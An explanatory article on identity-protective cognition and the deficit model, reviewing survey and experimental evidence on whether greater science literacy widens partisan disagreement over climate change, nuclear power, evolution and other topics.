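# Identity-protective cognition and whether more information widens disagreement about science

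## Two explanations of why people disagree about settled science

Identity-protective cognition is the proposed tendency of people to accept or dismiss evidence so as to keep beliefs that mark them as members of their group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several co-authors put the idea forward in 2007. He and various psychologists and legal scholars have since used it to explain why the public stays divided over questions that scientists regard as largely answered. An older and more intuitive explanation is that people reject scientific findings because they know or understand too little science. If so, people who learn more should come to agree, whereas on Kahan's view the best informed may disagree the most. Most of the evidence comes from American surveys and experiments on a few politically charged topics, especially climate change.

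Almost all climate scientists agree that the planet is warming and that human activity is the main cause. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 48% of 3,524 American adults surveyed in March 2026 shared that view. Three quarters of Democrats and people who lean Democratic held it, compared with 21% of Republicans and people who lean Republican, and the gap has been at least 46 points in every survey Pew has run on the question since 2016. The gap was much smaller in 2001, when, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human pollution for rising temperatures. By March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. Republicans moved away from the scientific view while the evidence for it grew stronger, which is hard to explain if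 evidence by itself brings people together.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that people reject scientific findings mainly because they lack knowledge or understanding of them. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, trace much of its influence to Jon Miller, who in 1983 defined science literacy as a grasp of basic scientific words and facts, of how science proceeds, and of the policy questions it raises. By that standard most American adults were scientifically illiterate, and the finding led to calls for more science education and outreach. In Britain a similar push came from Bodmer's report *The public understanding of science* (1985), which opened the way to a large expansion of science communication.

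Simis and colleagues also say the model assumes that every member of the public interprets a given fact in the same way, and that people who reason objectively will end up supporting science. They want scientists to give up the model, but they do not think knowledge is irrelevant, and they note that it is associated with greater support for science on some issues. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, likewise found that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science, though in a more complicated way than the model allows. So the question is how much of the disagreement a lack of knowledge explains, and on which topics.

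*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tests a stronger version of the deficit model, called the science comprehension thesis, which adds weak reasoning to missing knowledge as an explanation. Psychologists often distinguish quick, intuitive judgement (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Most people judge most risks using System 1, which makes a terrorist attack feel vivid and a gradual rise in average temperature feel remote. Even someone who has heard the facts about climate change may therefore underrate the danger.

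If that is right, concern about climate change should rise with scientific knowledge and numerical skill. Kahan and colleagues put more weight on a further prediction, about groups. A defender of the science comprehension thesis can accept that people copy the opinions of those around them, and explain this as another mental shortcut for people who cannot weigh the evidence themselves. But then the people with the most knowledge and skill should need the shortcut least, and the gap between opposing groups should shrink among them as both sides move towards the scientific consensus.

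The prediction assumes that general scientific competence exposes people to the evidence on the disputed topic, or at least helps them judge it. A person can know that an electron is smaller than an atom without having read anything about the atmosphere.

### A belief as a badge of membership

The rival theory starts from the fact that people depend on others. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argue that individuals have a large emotional and material stake in their standing within groups that share their moral outlook. That stake usually has nothing to do with science. But occasionally, opposing answers to a factual question become symbols of membership in competing groups, so that others infer which side a person is on from their opinion about, for example, the cause of global warming.

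Once that has happened, an individual has a stronger incentive to agree with the group than to be right. Nothing an ordinary person believes about the climate, or does as a consumer or voter because of that belief, will noticeably change the climate or the policy. Being wrong therefore does that person almost no harm, while disagreeing with the group can do a great deal. Kahan and his co-authors (2012) give two examples of people who can expect to be shunned by their colleagues: an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells them that climate change worries him, and an English professor in Boston who tells them that she thinks the scientific consensus is a "hoax".

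Kahan and colleagues make this argument in words, but it can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that one person's belief changes the outcome, *B* what that person would gain from the better outcome, and *c* what they would lose socially by dissenting. Holding an accurate but unpopular belief benefits the individual only if *pB* is greater than *c*. In a country of millions, *p* is close to zero, so even a modest *c* is larger than *pB*. If everybody formed accurate beliefs together, though, each would receive the whole of *B*, which may be far larger than *c*. Society therefore suffers when people do what benefits them individually and agree with their group, because it fails to converge on the facts it needs, or converges too slowly. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by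 grazing one more animal.

The incentive argument explains why the refinery worker would guard what he says, but not why he would disbelieve the scientists. He could believe them and keep quiet at work, which would serve him just as well if only the incentives mattered. To explain the distorted belief, Kahan and colleagues propose that people unconsciously seek out and credit congenial information, partly to protect their standing and partly to avoid the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with their values. This psychological mechanism is a separate empirical claim, which the incentive argument does not prove.

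The theory differs most sharply from the deficit model on the effect of knowledge and reasoning skill. People who know little science can still work out what their friends think about climate change, because that takes only ordinary social competence. People with more knowledge and skill are under the same social pressure, but they are better able to find the flaw in an unwelcome study or an obscure figure that supports their side. The theory therefore predicts that the gap between groups will not shrink among the most capable people and may well grow.

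Kahan and colleagues stress that this pattern is rare. Americans do not divide by political outlook over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, over the health risk of mobile phone radiation, or over whether a common currency works better than barter. On such questions, people at every level of science comprehension generally reach positions that fit the best evidence, and there is every reason to expect those with higher comprehension to do better still. The deficit model could therefore be roughly true of most science even if the theory is right. The theory does not explain why a particular fact becomes tied to group identity. Rekker (2021), in *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, argues that psychological accounts in general take the clash between a finding and a political identity as given, and that explaining its origin requires studying parties,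 ideologies and interest groups. Such research would need to explain the change in Gallup's figures since 2001, for example.

### Where the idea came from

The account of the psychological mechanism goes back to the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. Later researchers usually use "motivated reasoning" only for the directional kind. In Kunda's example, someone who wants to believe they will do well academically recalls more of their past successes than their failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits them to study. They don't notice that they searched their memory only for support, or that a different wish would have led them to different memories.

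Kunda thought that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. This limit has two implications for Kahan's theory. Strong enough evidence should sometimes persuade people against their wishes. But if the need to justify a belief is what limits wishful thinking, people who are good at constructing justifications have more freedom to believe what they wish.

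She also recorded an objection, raised by critics since the 1970s, that people may reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible given their existing beliefs, rather than because they want them to be true. A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not, and swapped the research methods between the two so that neither conclusion always came with the better design. Participants judged whichever study agreed with them to be better conducted, and became more confident in their views. The experimenters attributed this largely to inference rather than motivation, since it can be reasonable to trust a study less when it contradicts much else that one believes.

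Sherman and Cohen (2006), in *The Psychology of Self-Defense*, reinterpreted the result as identity defence. In their account, people need to see themselves as good and competent, and that self-image includes their group memberships and political convictions. A study that undermines the death penalty threatens a reader's identity as a "law and order" conservative, so the reader looks for faults in it. Researchers can test this by asking people to write about an unrelated value that matters to them, such as friendship, before showing them the threatening evidence. If people then judge the evidence more fairly, self-protection probably contributed to their bias, because writing about friendship does not change their beliefs about deterrence. Sherman and Cohen report that such exercises can reduce or even eliminate defensive responses, but also describe circumstances in which the exercises backfire.

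Kahan's group connected this work to the study of risk. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) began with the "white-male effect", the well-documented finding that white men in America worry less than women and minorities about dangers ranging from pollution and handguns to blood transfusions and red meat. A lack of scientific information among women and minorities does not explain the effect, because the differences remain after researchers control for education, and men and women differ even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. The idea that women worry more because they care for others does not explain it either, since African American men give answers much like women's.

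In a study of 1,800 people, Kahan and colleagues found that race and gender mattered only in combination with certain values. The unusually fearless men were those who favoured social hierarchy and individual self-reliance. Kahan later remarked on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that there is really no white-male effect, only a "white male hierarch individualist effect". He and his colleagues argued that these men dismiss a danger when people blame it on activities central to their social roles, and that other groups do the same when their own roles come under attack. That explanation fits the pattern, but the study measured values and opinions without varying the threat to anyone's identity, so the motive remained an inference.

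### What the researchers measure

The values in question are cultural worldviews, defined by a person's position on two scales that derive from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. On the first, which runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, people agree or disagree with statements such as a call to dramatically reduce inequalities of wealth, race and sex. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes statements about whether government should limit people's choices for the good of society. Kahan and colleagues call people in the top half of both scales hierarchical individualists and people in the bottom half of both egalitarian communitarians. Hierarchical individualists tend to be more conservative and Republican, but worldviews overlap only modestly with party. Some studies use party and ideology instead because readers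 know them better.

Science literacy is a score on a short test of basic scientific facts and methods. Kahan's team took its test from the US National Science Foundation, with true-or-false items such as "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" (false). Numeracy is the ability and disposition to use quantitative information, and researchers measure it with word problems. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker must work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents. The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Researchers also use problems like this, where the obvious answer is wrong, to measure cognitive reflection, the disposition to check a tempting first answer before giving it.

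These scores matter to the dispute because of what statisticians call an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. The invented figures below show the percentage of people who accept a scientific finding in two political groups, at two levels of knowledge.

| Invented case | Left, low knowledge | Left, high knowledge | Right, low knowledge | Right, high knowledge | Gap at low and high knowledge |
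|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel slopes | 60 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 30 and 30 |
| Convergence | 60 | 80 | 30 | 75 | 30 and 5 |
| Unequal slopes | 60 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 30 and 50 |
| Opposite slopes | 60 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 30 and 60 |

In a regression model, acceptance can be written as *a + bK + cP + d(K × P)*, where *K* is 0 for low and 1 for high knowledge, and *P* is 0 for the left and 1 for the right. The interaction, *d*, is the difference that knowledge makes on the right minus the difference it makes on the left. It is 0 with parallel slopes, +25 with convergence, −20 with unequal slopes and −30 with opposite slopes. The deficit model predicts convergence. A negative *d* counts against that prediction, but it covers two different situations. With opposite slopes, knowledgeable people on the right accept the science less than their less knowledgeable allies do. With unequal slopes, knowledge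 goes with greater acceptance on both sides, and the gap widens only because the left gains more.

Pew's survey shows an interaction between party and education, which is used here in place of science literacy. Among Democrats, 63% of those with a high school diploma or less attribute warming mostly to human activity, compared with 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the share is about one in five at every level of education. The party gap is therefore roughly 43 points among the least educated and 70 among the most educated. Republicans with postgraduate degrees are also more likely than the least educated Republicans to attribute warming to natural patterns (48% compared with 29%).

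### Three claims that need different evidence

Pew's figures support the survey claim, which is that opposing groups disagree more among their more knowledgeable members (here, the more educated). The best-known evidence for it is the 2012 survey by Kahan's team. Such a survey compares different people at one moment and gives them nothing to read, so it cannot show how they formed their opinions. Perhaps well-informed people follow politics more closely and hear more of their own side's arguments, in which case the gap could widen without anyone misreading evidence.

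The reasoning claim is that more skilled reasoners interpret the same data with more political bias. To test it, researchers have to show everyone the same figures, randomly vary which side the figures favour, and check people's answers against the correct one, as Kahan's team did in an experiment on gun control. This bias might contribute to the gaps that surveys find. Even if it is real, it might make little difference, since few people form their views on the climate by working through tables of numbers.

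The updating claim is that people with opposing views move further apart after receiving the same new evidence. Testing this requires measuring their beliefs before and after, or comparing them with similar people who saw no evidence. Biased interpretation does not always widen the gap. Suppose one person thinks it 80% likely that humans are warming the planet, another thinks it 20% likely, and both read a strong study showing that humans are. The believer moves to 84%. A fair reading would move the doubter to 35%, but the doubter looks for flaws in the study and moves only to 26%. Despite the doubter's bias, the gap narrows from 60 percentage points to 58.

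The research literature gives good reason to distinguish how people judge evidence from how they update their beliefs. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats these as separate stages and reports a proposal that motives can affect how people select and weigh evidence but not how they then revise their beliefs. It also reports mixed findings on ability. Some studies link better scientific reasoning to less motivated reasoning, while others find that capable people use their skills to defend what they already think. Recent work on several other traits finds no stable differences between individuals.

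Writers on climate communication often move from the claim that identity shapes how people process information to the claim that facts won't persuade them, without acknowledging the step. In *Climate Change Denial as Identity Defence*, Ebrahimi (2025) draws on research about identity, emotion and the brain to argue that denial reflects how people process information, not how much they know. He or she recommends moving from fact-based persuasion towards empathy and trust. Empathy may well be good advice, but the case against fact-based persuasion depends on what people believe after they receive facts. Neither a gap in belief between educated partisans nor a biased reading of a table can establish that.

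## The 2012 survey on climate change and nuclear power

Kahan and colleagues ran their survey online in January 2010 and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012. The 1,540 respondents belonged to a panel that the polling firm Knowledge Networks recruited to represent American adults. They rated how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 ("no risk") to 10 ("extreme risk"), and did the same for nuclear power. The average rating was 5.7 for climate change and 6.1 for nuclear power.

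Respondents also answered 8 questions about science and 14 about numbers. About two thirds (68%) knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses, but only 12% gave the right price for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. Only 3% correctly answered the hardest question, which described 100 women with a lump in the breast, 10 of whom have cancer. A mammogram gives a positive result for 9 of those 10 and a false positive for 9 of the other 90, so a woman who tests positive has a 9 in 18 chance of having cancer.

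Kahan and colleagues merged the two tests into one score because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. Their main analysis therefore cannot show whether a result comes from knowledge of science or from skill with numbers.

### Concern about climate change

People with higher scores worried very slightly less about climate change, whereas they would have worried more if the science comprehension thesis were right. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk*, Kahan reports that the less concerned respondents answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly on average, and the more concerned answered 12.3.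 He calls the difference trivial, and it is, but it still counts against the thesis. The margin of error on a correlation in a sample of this size is only about 0.05 either way, so the results rule out a clear rise in concern.

Values made far more difference. Egalitarian communitarians gave climate change an average rating of 7.4, and hierarchical individualists gave it 3.15. Hierarchical individualists did slightly better on both tests, with 6.3 correct answers against 6.0 in science and 8.0 against 7.5 in numeracy. A lack of general scientific knowledge therefore cannot explain why they worried less.

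People with higher combined scores were slightly more concerned among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of +0.08) and slightly less concerned among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people who did best on the tests.

Kahan and colleagues took this as evidence against the science comprehension thesis, which predicts that the gap shrinks among people who can judge the evidence. If the thesis were right, hierarchical individualists who were good at science and mathematics would have been closer to climate scientists in their views than other hierarchical individualists were, but they were further away. Group opinion seems to matter most to people who have these skills, so it is hard to see it as a substitute for them.

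The result doesn't depend on the unusual worldview scales. The gap also widened as scores rose when Kahan and colleagues used party and ideology instead and added the climate and nuclear ratings together. But worldviews predicted concern about climate change better. In the model, a typical egalitarian communitarian and a typical hierarchical individualist were 1.54 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.09 for a typical liberal Democrat and a typical conservative Republican.

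### How much the gap widens

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. For hierarchical individualists, 0.12 squared is 0.0144, so test scores account for about 1.4% of the variation in concern. For egalitarian communitarians, the share is about 0.6%. Within either group, knowing someone's score would be almost no help in guessing how worried they are.

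The regression in the paper's supplement makes it possible to put the widening in points on the rating scale. For climate change, the model is

*concern = −0.04K − 0.46H − 0.30I − 0.05(H × K) − 0.02(I × K)*

where *K* is the combined test score, *H* is hierarchy and *I* is individualism. All the quantities, including concern, are in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation above the average scores higher than roughly 84% of people. The last two terms are the interactions, and their negative signs mean that hierarchy and individualism go with a larger drop in concern among people with higher scores.

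The table shows the ratings that this model and the matching nuclear power model predict for people one standard deviation below (*K* = −1) or above (*K* = 1) the average on both worldview scales. These people hold stronger views than the average member of their group, so their ratings are further apart than the group averages of 7.4 and 3.15. The ratings are on the original 0 to 10 scale, and the gaps come from unrounded figures.

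| Topic | Egalitarian communitarian, low score | Egalitarian communitarian, high score | Hierarchical individualist, low score | Hierarchical individualist, high score | Gap at low and high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 8.2 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 4.7 and 5.6 |
| Nuclear power | 7.7 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 and 2.6 |

On climate change, the gap grows by about one point, or a fifth, between low and high scorers. Most of the increase comes from hierarchical individualists, who are less worried at higher scores, while egalitarian communitarians' worry barely changes. But the two groups are already 4.7 points apart among low scorers, so something other than scientific knowledge and numerical skill must produce most of the disagreement.

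Other figures in the supplement give the same impression. Adding the two worldview scales to the model raises the share of variation it explains from 1% to 30%. Adding the interactions raises it to 31% after rounding, but the published test statistic implies an actual increase of about 0.3 percentage points. Together, the two interactions barely pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only the one with hierarchy passes it alone.

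This weakness matters more for Kahan's theory than for his case against the science comprehension thesis. The thesis holds only if the gap shrinks as scores rise, which would require hierarchical individualists with high scores to be much more worried than those with low scores. The survey gives no sign of that. Allowing for sampling error, the correlation among hierarchical individualists probably lies between −0.23 and −0.01. The claim that knowledge and skill widen the gap therefore depends on an effect that could be close to zero, and one survey would be weak evidence for it.

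### The result on nuclear power

Kahan and colleagues also report that the two groups were further apart on nuclear power at higher scores. This is correct but could easily mislead, because people with higher scores were less worried about nuclear power whatever their worldview. The gap widened because concern fell by about 2.2 points among hierarchical individualists and only 1.1 among egalitarian communitarians. In the terms of the earlier invented table, the two groups' slopes are unequal for nuclear power, whereas for climate change they are opposite, though shallow.

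The difference is a problem for the theory of identity-protective cognition. Egalitarian communitarians tend to distrust industry and usually worry about nuclear power. If people use knowledge and skill to defend their group's positions, the egalitarian communitarians with the highest scores should be the most worried. Instead they are less worried than those with lower scores, and their estimated rating of 6.6 is close to the 6.2 of a hierarchical individualist with a low score. The theory is still consistent with this result if something else lowers everyone's concern as scores rise and group loyalty only slows the fall among egalitarian communitarians. The survey doesn't test that extra assumption.

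One possible explanation for the slight overall fall in concern about climate change is that people who are comfortable with numbers give lower ratings to technological dangers in general. The correlation between the combined score and concern about nuclear power was about −0.30, much stronger than for climate change. If numerate people do rate dangers this way, the fall may have little to do with what they think of climate science. The widening gap between the two groups would remain, because a tendency they share would lower both groups' ratings equally.

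The nuclear result fits the deficit model slightly better than the climate result does. If better-informed people have good reason to regard nuclear power as less dangerous than the public believes, then both groups learn something as their knowledge grows. But the model also predicts that the two groups will end up closer together, and they do not.

### Education and party in earlier surveys

Sociologists had already found that education widens the political gap on climate change. *Education, politics and opinions about climate change* (Hamilton, 2010) analysed two telephone surveys from 2008, one of 541 people in New Hampshire and the other of 1,008 in rural Michigan. Both surveys asked respondents how well they understood global warming and whether it would pose a serious threat in their lifetime.

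Among New Hampshire respondents who said they did not understand global warming very well, 43% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected it to pose a serious threat. Among those who said they understood it very well, 64% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans did, a gap of 50 points rather than 2. In Hamilton's model, each step up in self-rated understanding roughly doubled the odds that a strong Democrat saw a threat and cut the odds for a strong Republican by about a third.

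The interaction between party and self-rated understanding was significant only in the New Hampshire survey, and the interaction between party and education only in the Michigan survey. As Hamilton notes, self-rated understanding is also a doubtful measure of knowledge, since someone who has heard many arguments that warming is a hoax may feel very well informed. He adds that an analysis of quiz scores from the General Social Survey found that people who knew more science were simply more concerned.

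*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) used ten national Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, each with about 1,000 respondents. Among liberals, 62% of those without a college degree and 82% of those with one believed that the effects of global warming had already begun. Among conservatives, the figures were 42% and 43%. The gap was wider among graduates because liberals with a degree were more likely to believe this than other liberals, while conservatives with a degree were no more sceptical than other conservatives. Republicans with a degree were slightly more likely to believe it than Republicans without one (45% against 40%).

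Self-rated understanding gave a different pattern in the same polls. Among conservatives, 36% of those who said they understood the issue very well thought warming had begun, against 46% of the rest. Among liberals, the figures were 83% and 64%. The best evidence that knowledge makes conservatives more sceptical therefore comes from self-ratings, which are the weakest measure of knowledge. When McCright and Dunlap used education, which at least reflects time spent learning, conservatives' views hardly varied with it.

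Researchers have repeatedly found the same general pattern since. Brown and Hamilton (2021) report that the relationship between education and opinion has repeatedly varied with politics on a number of environmental issues. In Pew's March 2026 survey, more educated Democrats were much more likely than less educated Democrats to accept human-caused warming, while education made almost no difference among Republicans. The survey claim is therefore secure for American opinion on climate change if it means only that the political gap is wider among more knowledgeable people, not that knowledgeable people on the right reject the science more often.

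### What the survey could not establish

The 2012 survey used a single rating of risk, which makes it hard to say what respondents disagreed about. Someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still rate the risk at 4, because they expect societies to adapt or are comparing it with nuclear war. A person might also use the number to express an attitude. Kahan and colleagues defend the question on the ground that answers correlate highly with more specific beliefs about the same danger. The Gallup polls partly support this defence, since McCright and Dunlap found interactions between education and politics in beliefs about the cause and timing of warming, as well as in worry and perceived threat. The survey claim therefore holds for factual beliefs, although the exact shape of the pattern may depend on the question.

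A more serious limitation is that the survey measured people's knowledge but did not vary it. People who scored well on the tests may also have had more education or followed politics more closely, and either of these, rather than knowledge, might explain the wider gap among them. The main regressions included only worldviews, test scores and the interactions between them, so they could not separate these influences. Measurement error may also contribute. If people with low scores answer the worldview questions more carelessly, their answers will reflect their real values less accurately, and the gap between the groups will look smaller among them than it is.

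The earlier surveys suggest a plausible alternative that doesn't require skilled reasoners to be especially biased. McCright and Dunlap argue that liberals and conservatives get their information from different politicians and news outlets, so the people who pay the most attention get the most one-sided information. Hamilton gives examples of what educated conservatives might encounter, such as reports that Mars is warming, offered as proof that the Sun is to blame, or that part of Antarctica is cooling. A reader who trusts the source could accept such arguments without trying to protect an identity. This doesn't explain why people trust the sources they do, and group loyalty may well influence that choice. But on this account, the bias lies in what people read and whom they trust, and their reasoning skill doesn't widen the gap.

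The alternative also bears on the deficit model. If educated conservatives have mostly read poor arguments, they do lack good evidence about the climate, even if they do well on a test about electrons and antibiotics. McCright and Dunlap nevertheless conclude that simply providing more information is unlikely to persuade people on the right. Their polls cannot settle that, because a degree does not show how much climate science someone has learned, and the pollsters gave nobody any new information. The 2012 paper similarly suggests that communicating sound scientific information is unlikely to end the conflict by itself. Both predictions may be right, but they concern the updating claim, for which neither study has evidence.

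Kahan and colleagues were more careful about the psychological mechanism, calling their explanation provisional and in need of experimental testing. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, written while the study was still a working paper, Kahan denied that science literacy or numeracy causes the conflict and blamed the hostile meanings that climate change has acquired. Yet the paper's title refers to a "polarizing impact", and Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy* said that high science literacy "actually boosts" the likelihood that certain people will challenge climate science. Both phrases imply causation, which a survey taken at one time cannot establish.

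### A test of whether science literacy increases bias

Fischer, Huff and Said (2022), in *Polarized climate change beliefs*, tested the proposed mechanism directly. In a national study of Americans, they examined how people interpret evidence about climate change and how they revise their beliefs over repeated updates, neither of which can be observed in a survey of opinions. If science literacy makes people better at defending their side, those with more of it should interpret the evidence with more bias and move further apart as they revise their beliefs.

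In the preprint *Politicized climate science*, Fischer, Huff and Said found the familiar survey pattern of a wider political gap among more science-literate people. They also found strong motivated reasoning, but little evidence that science literacy strengthened it or drove opposing people further apart as they updated their beliefs.

At least for science literacy, the result contradicts the part of the 2012 interpretation that said the gap widens because skilled people are better able to defend their group's position. The most science-literate participants still disagreed the most, so the result does not support the science comprehension thesis. It also does not refute the broader idea of identity-protective cognition, because people could protect their identities to much the same extent whatever they know about science.

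There are two reasons not to treat the mechanism as disproved. First, failing to find an interaction doesn't show that there is none, and Kahan and colleagues warn that such interactions tend to be small and easy to miss in modest samples. Second, the 2012 score consisted mostly of numeracy questions, so a result about science literacy covers only part of what the score measured. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) reports two British studies, in which 556 and 1,198 participants interpreted invented data on whether stricter regulation reduces carbon emissions. Participants' attitudes to regulation influenced how they read the data, but more numerate participants were no more prone to this than others.

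Greater exposure to political argument could explain the wider gap among the knowledgeable, even if knowledge does not make people more biased. Suppose two conservatives are equally inclined to believe a column that mocks climate scientists. One reads such a column every week, while the other reads about climate change once a year. The first will probably end up more sceptical and, having read more about science, may also do better on a science test. A regular reader of liberal newspapers could become less sceptical for the same reason. The gap would then be widest among the best informed, and researchers could not tell whether exposure or bias had caused it from a survey that did not record what people had read.

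## Which scientific topics show the pattern, and in which countries

The surveys described so far cover only climate change and nuclear power in the United States. A wider gap among knowledgeable people would be stronger evidence against the deficit model if it also appeared on other topics and in other countries. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for this pattern on six topics: stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution, climate change, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. They used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a representative survey of Americans.

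### Six topics in the General Social Survey

Drummond and Fischhoff measured education in three ways. General education was the highest level a person had completed, from no high school diploma to a graduate degree. Science education had two levels, and people counted as "high" if they had taken science in both high school and college. Science literacy was a score from 0 to 11 on a test of basic science. They measured political identity on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and religious identity by whether people called their religion liberal, moderate or fundamentalist.

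For each topic, the researchers built a regression model that predicted agreement with the scientific evidence from all these measures, along with age, gender, race and, where they had it, trust in scientists. They then added interactions between one measure of education and one measure of identity, one at a time. Six interactions for each of six topics made 36 tests, so the researchers discussed only results that passed a strict threshold (*p* < 0.01). If education were unrelated to all of the gaps, fewer than one of the 36 tests would be expected to pass, but 16 did. The table shows which ones.

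| Topic | Respondents | Political gap wider with more | Religious gap wider with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | general education, science education, science literacy | general education, science literacy |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | general education, science education | general education, science education |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | general education, science education, science literacy | general education, science education |
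| Climate change | 141 | science education, science literacy | none |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | none | none |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | none | none |

The size of the widening varied by topic. On stem cells, each interaction with politics accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation that the rest of the model didn't explain. On the Big Bang, science education had a substantial effect. Conservatives generally had lower odds of accepting the Big Bang than liberals, and the odds ratio between the two ends of the political scale was about five times as large among people with high science education as among the rest.

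Summaries of the study usually list climate change with the other three divided topics, but the evidence on it is much thinner. The survey included a climate question only in 2010, and only 141 people had answered every question needed for the climate model. The estimated interaction with science literacy was the largest in any of the linear models, accounting for almost 10% of the otherwise unexplained variation. But in such a small sample, only large estimates can pass a strict significance threshold, so those that pass tend to be exaggerated. The question was also a poor measure of belief, because people were told to assume that the climate was changing and then asked how much this concerned them. The larger surveys from Gallup and Pew are much better evidence on this topic.

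The researchers also tested whether knowledge of the topic itself widened the gap, using five questions about the polar regions for climate change and a separate measure for nanotechnology. They found no such effect for either topic. Neither test was a good check on the idea that people use what they know to defend their side, because the climate sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and liberals and conservatives did not differ on nanotechnology in the first place.

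Nanotechnology is also a small exception to Drummond and Fischhoff's main conclusion that wherever a political or religious divide existed, it was greater among people with more education. Religious fundamentalists were less likely than religious liberals to agree with the scientific evidence on nanotechnology, but the gap was no wider among people with more education, by any of the study's three measures.

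### What science literacy and trust predicted

Some of the results favour the deficit model. After allowing for politics, religion and schooling, each additional science literacy question answered correctly was associated with 18% higher odds of agreeing with scientists about the Big Bang, 15% for nanotechnology and 11% for evolution.

If these averages apply to moderates, combining them with the interactions gives a rough estimate for each political group. Each correct answer went with about 19% higher odds of accepting evolution for a liberal and 3% for a conservative. For the Big Bang, the figures were about 23% and 13%, a difference that could be due to chance. So conservatives with more science literacy did not reject either theory more often. On stem cells and climate change, the same calculation shows acceptance rising with science literacy among liberals and falling among conservatives.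 Acceptance of evolution and the Big Bang followed that pattern with science education. Among conservatives with equal schooling and test scores, those who had taken the science courses were less likely to accept either theory.

Trust in scientists was associated with acceptance more consistently than any measure of education was. The survey asked whether people had a great deal of confidence, only some or hardly any in those who run the scientific community. Each step up in confidence was associated with greater acceptance on all five topics where the researchers could include trust in the model. For example, the odds were 39% higher for evolution and 63% higher for nanotechnology. The people in the climate model were not asked about trust, but elsewhere in the survey trust and concern about climate change had a weak positive correlation (0.14).

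People who trusted scientists accepted more of what scientists say, whatever their politics. The political gap was about as wide among them as among people with less trust, and trust did not interact with politics, religion or education at the study's significance threshold. These results don't show that raising trust would raise acceptance, because someone who rejects evolution on religious grounds may lose confidence in scientists as a result.

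### Why education might widen the gap

Drummond and Fischhoff propose two explanations. The first, which is familiar, is that more educated people are better at motivated reasoning. The second is that education raises people's confidence faster than their knowledge. A conservative and a liberal who both become more confident will take more extreme positions and so move further apart, even if neither has become better at arguing.

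The second explanation better fits Hamilton's finding that the gap widens with self-rated understanding, because people who merely believe they understand global warming have confidence but no special skill. But confidence alone cannot explain why the gap follows party lines on some topics and not others, since it should also make people surer of their views on genetically modified food.

A third explanation, which the researchers call speculative, deals with that problem. Better-educated people may be more likely to know that their party or church has taken a side. At the time of the surveys, Americans had not divided along political or religious lines over genetically modified food, and the religious groups with a position on nanotechnology had done little to publicise it, so there was no group position for educated people to know. This resembles the explanation based on exposure to political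 argument, and it doesn't require anyone to misread evidence. The survey data can't distinguish between the three explanations.

### A list of seventeen topics

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, object that researchers have drawn general conclusions from a few unusually divisive topics. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) how much they agreed with 17 statements. The topics included global warming, evolution, vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy, the heritability of IQ and whether sexism explains the gender pay gap. A separate group had already judged all 17 to be politically divisive. Pennycook and his colleagues chose many topics on which they expected conservatives to be closer to the scientific position, to balance the familiar ones on which liberals are closer.

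Most of the topics divided the parties much less than people had supposed. Belief correlated with party or ideology at 0.20 or more, in either direction, on five topics in the first sample and three in the second. Only global warming and a statement about ambiguity in biological sex reached that level in both. Republicans believed less in global warming, with a correlation between party and belief of −0.45 in the first sample and −0.27 in the second.

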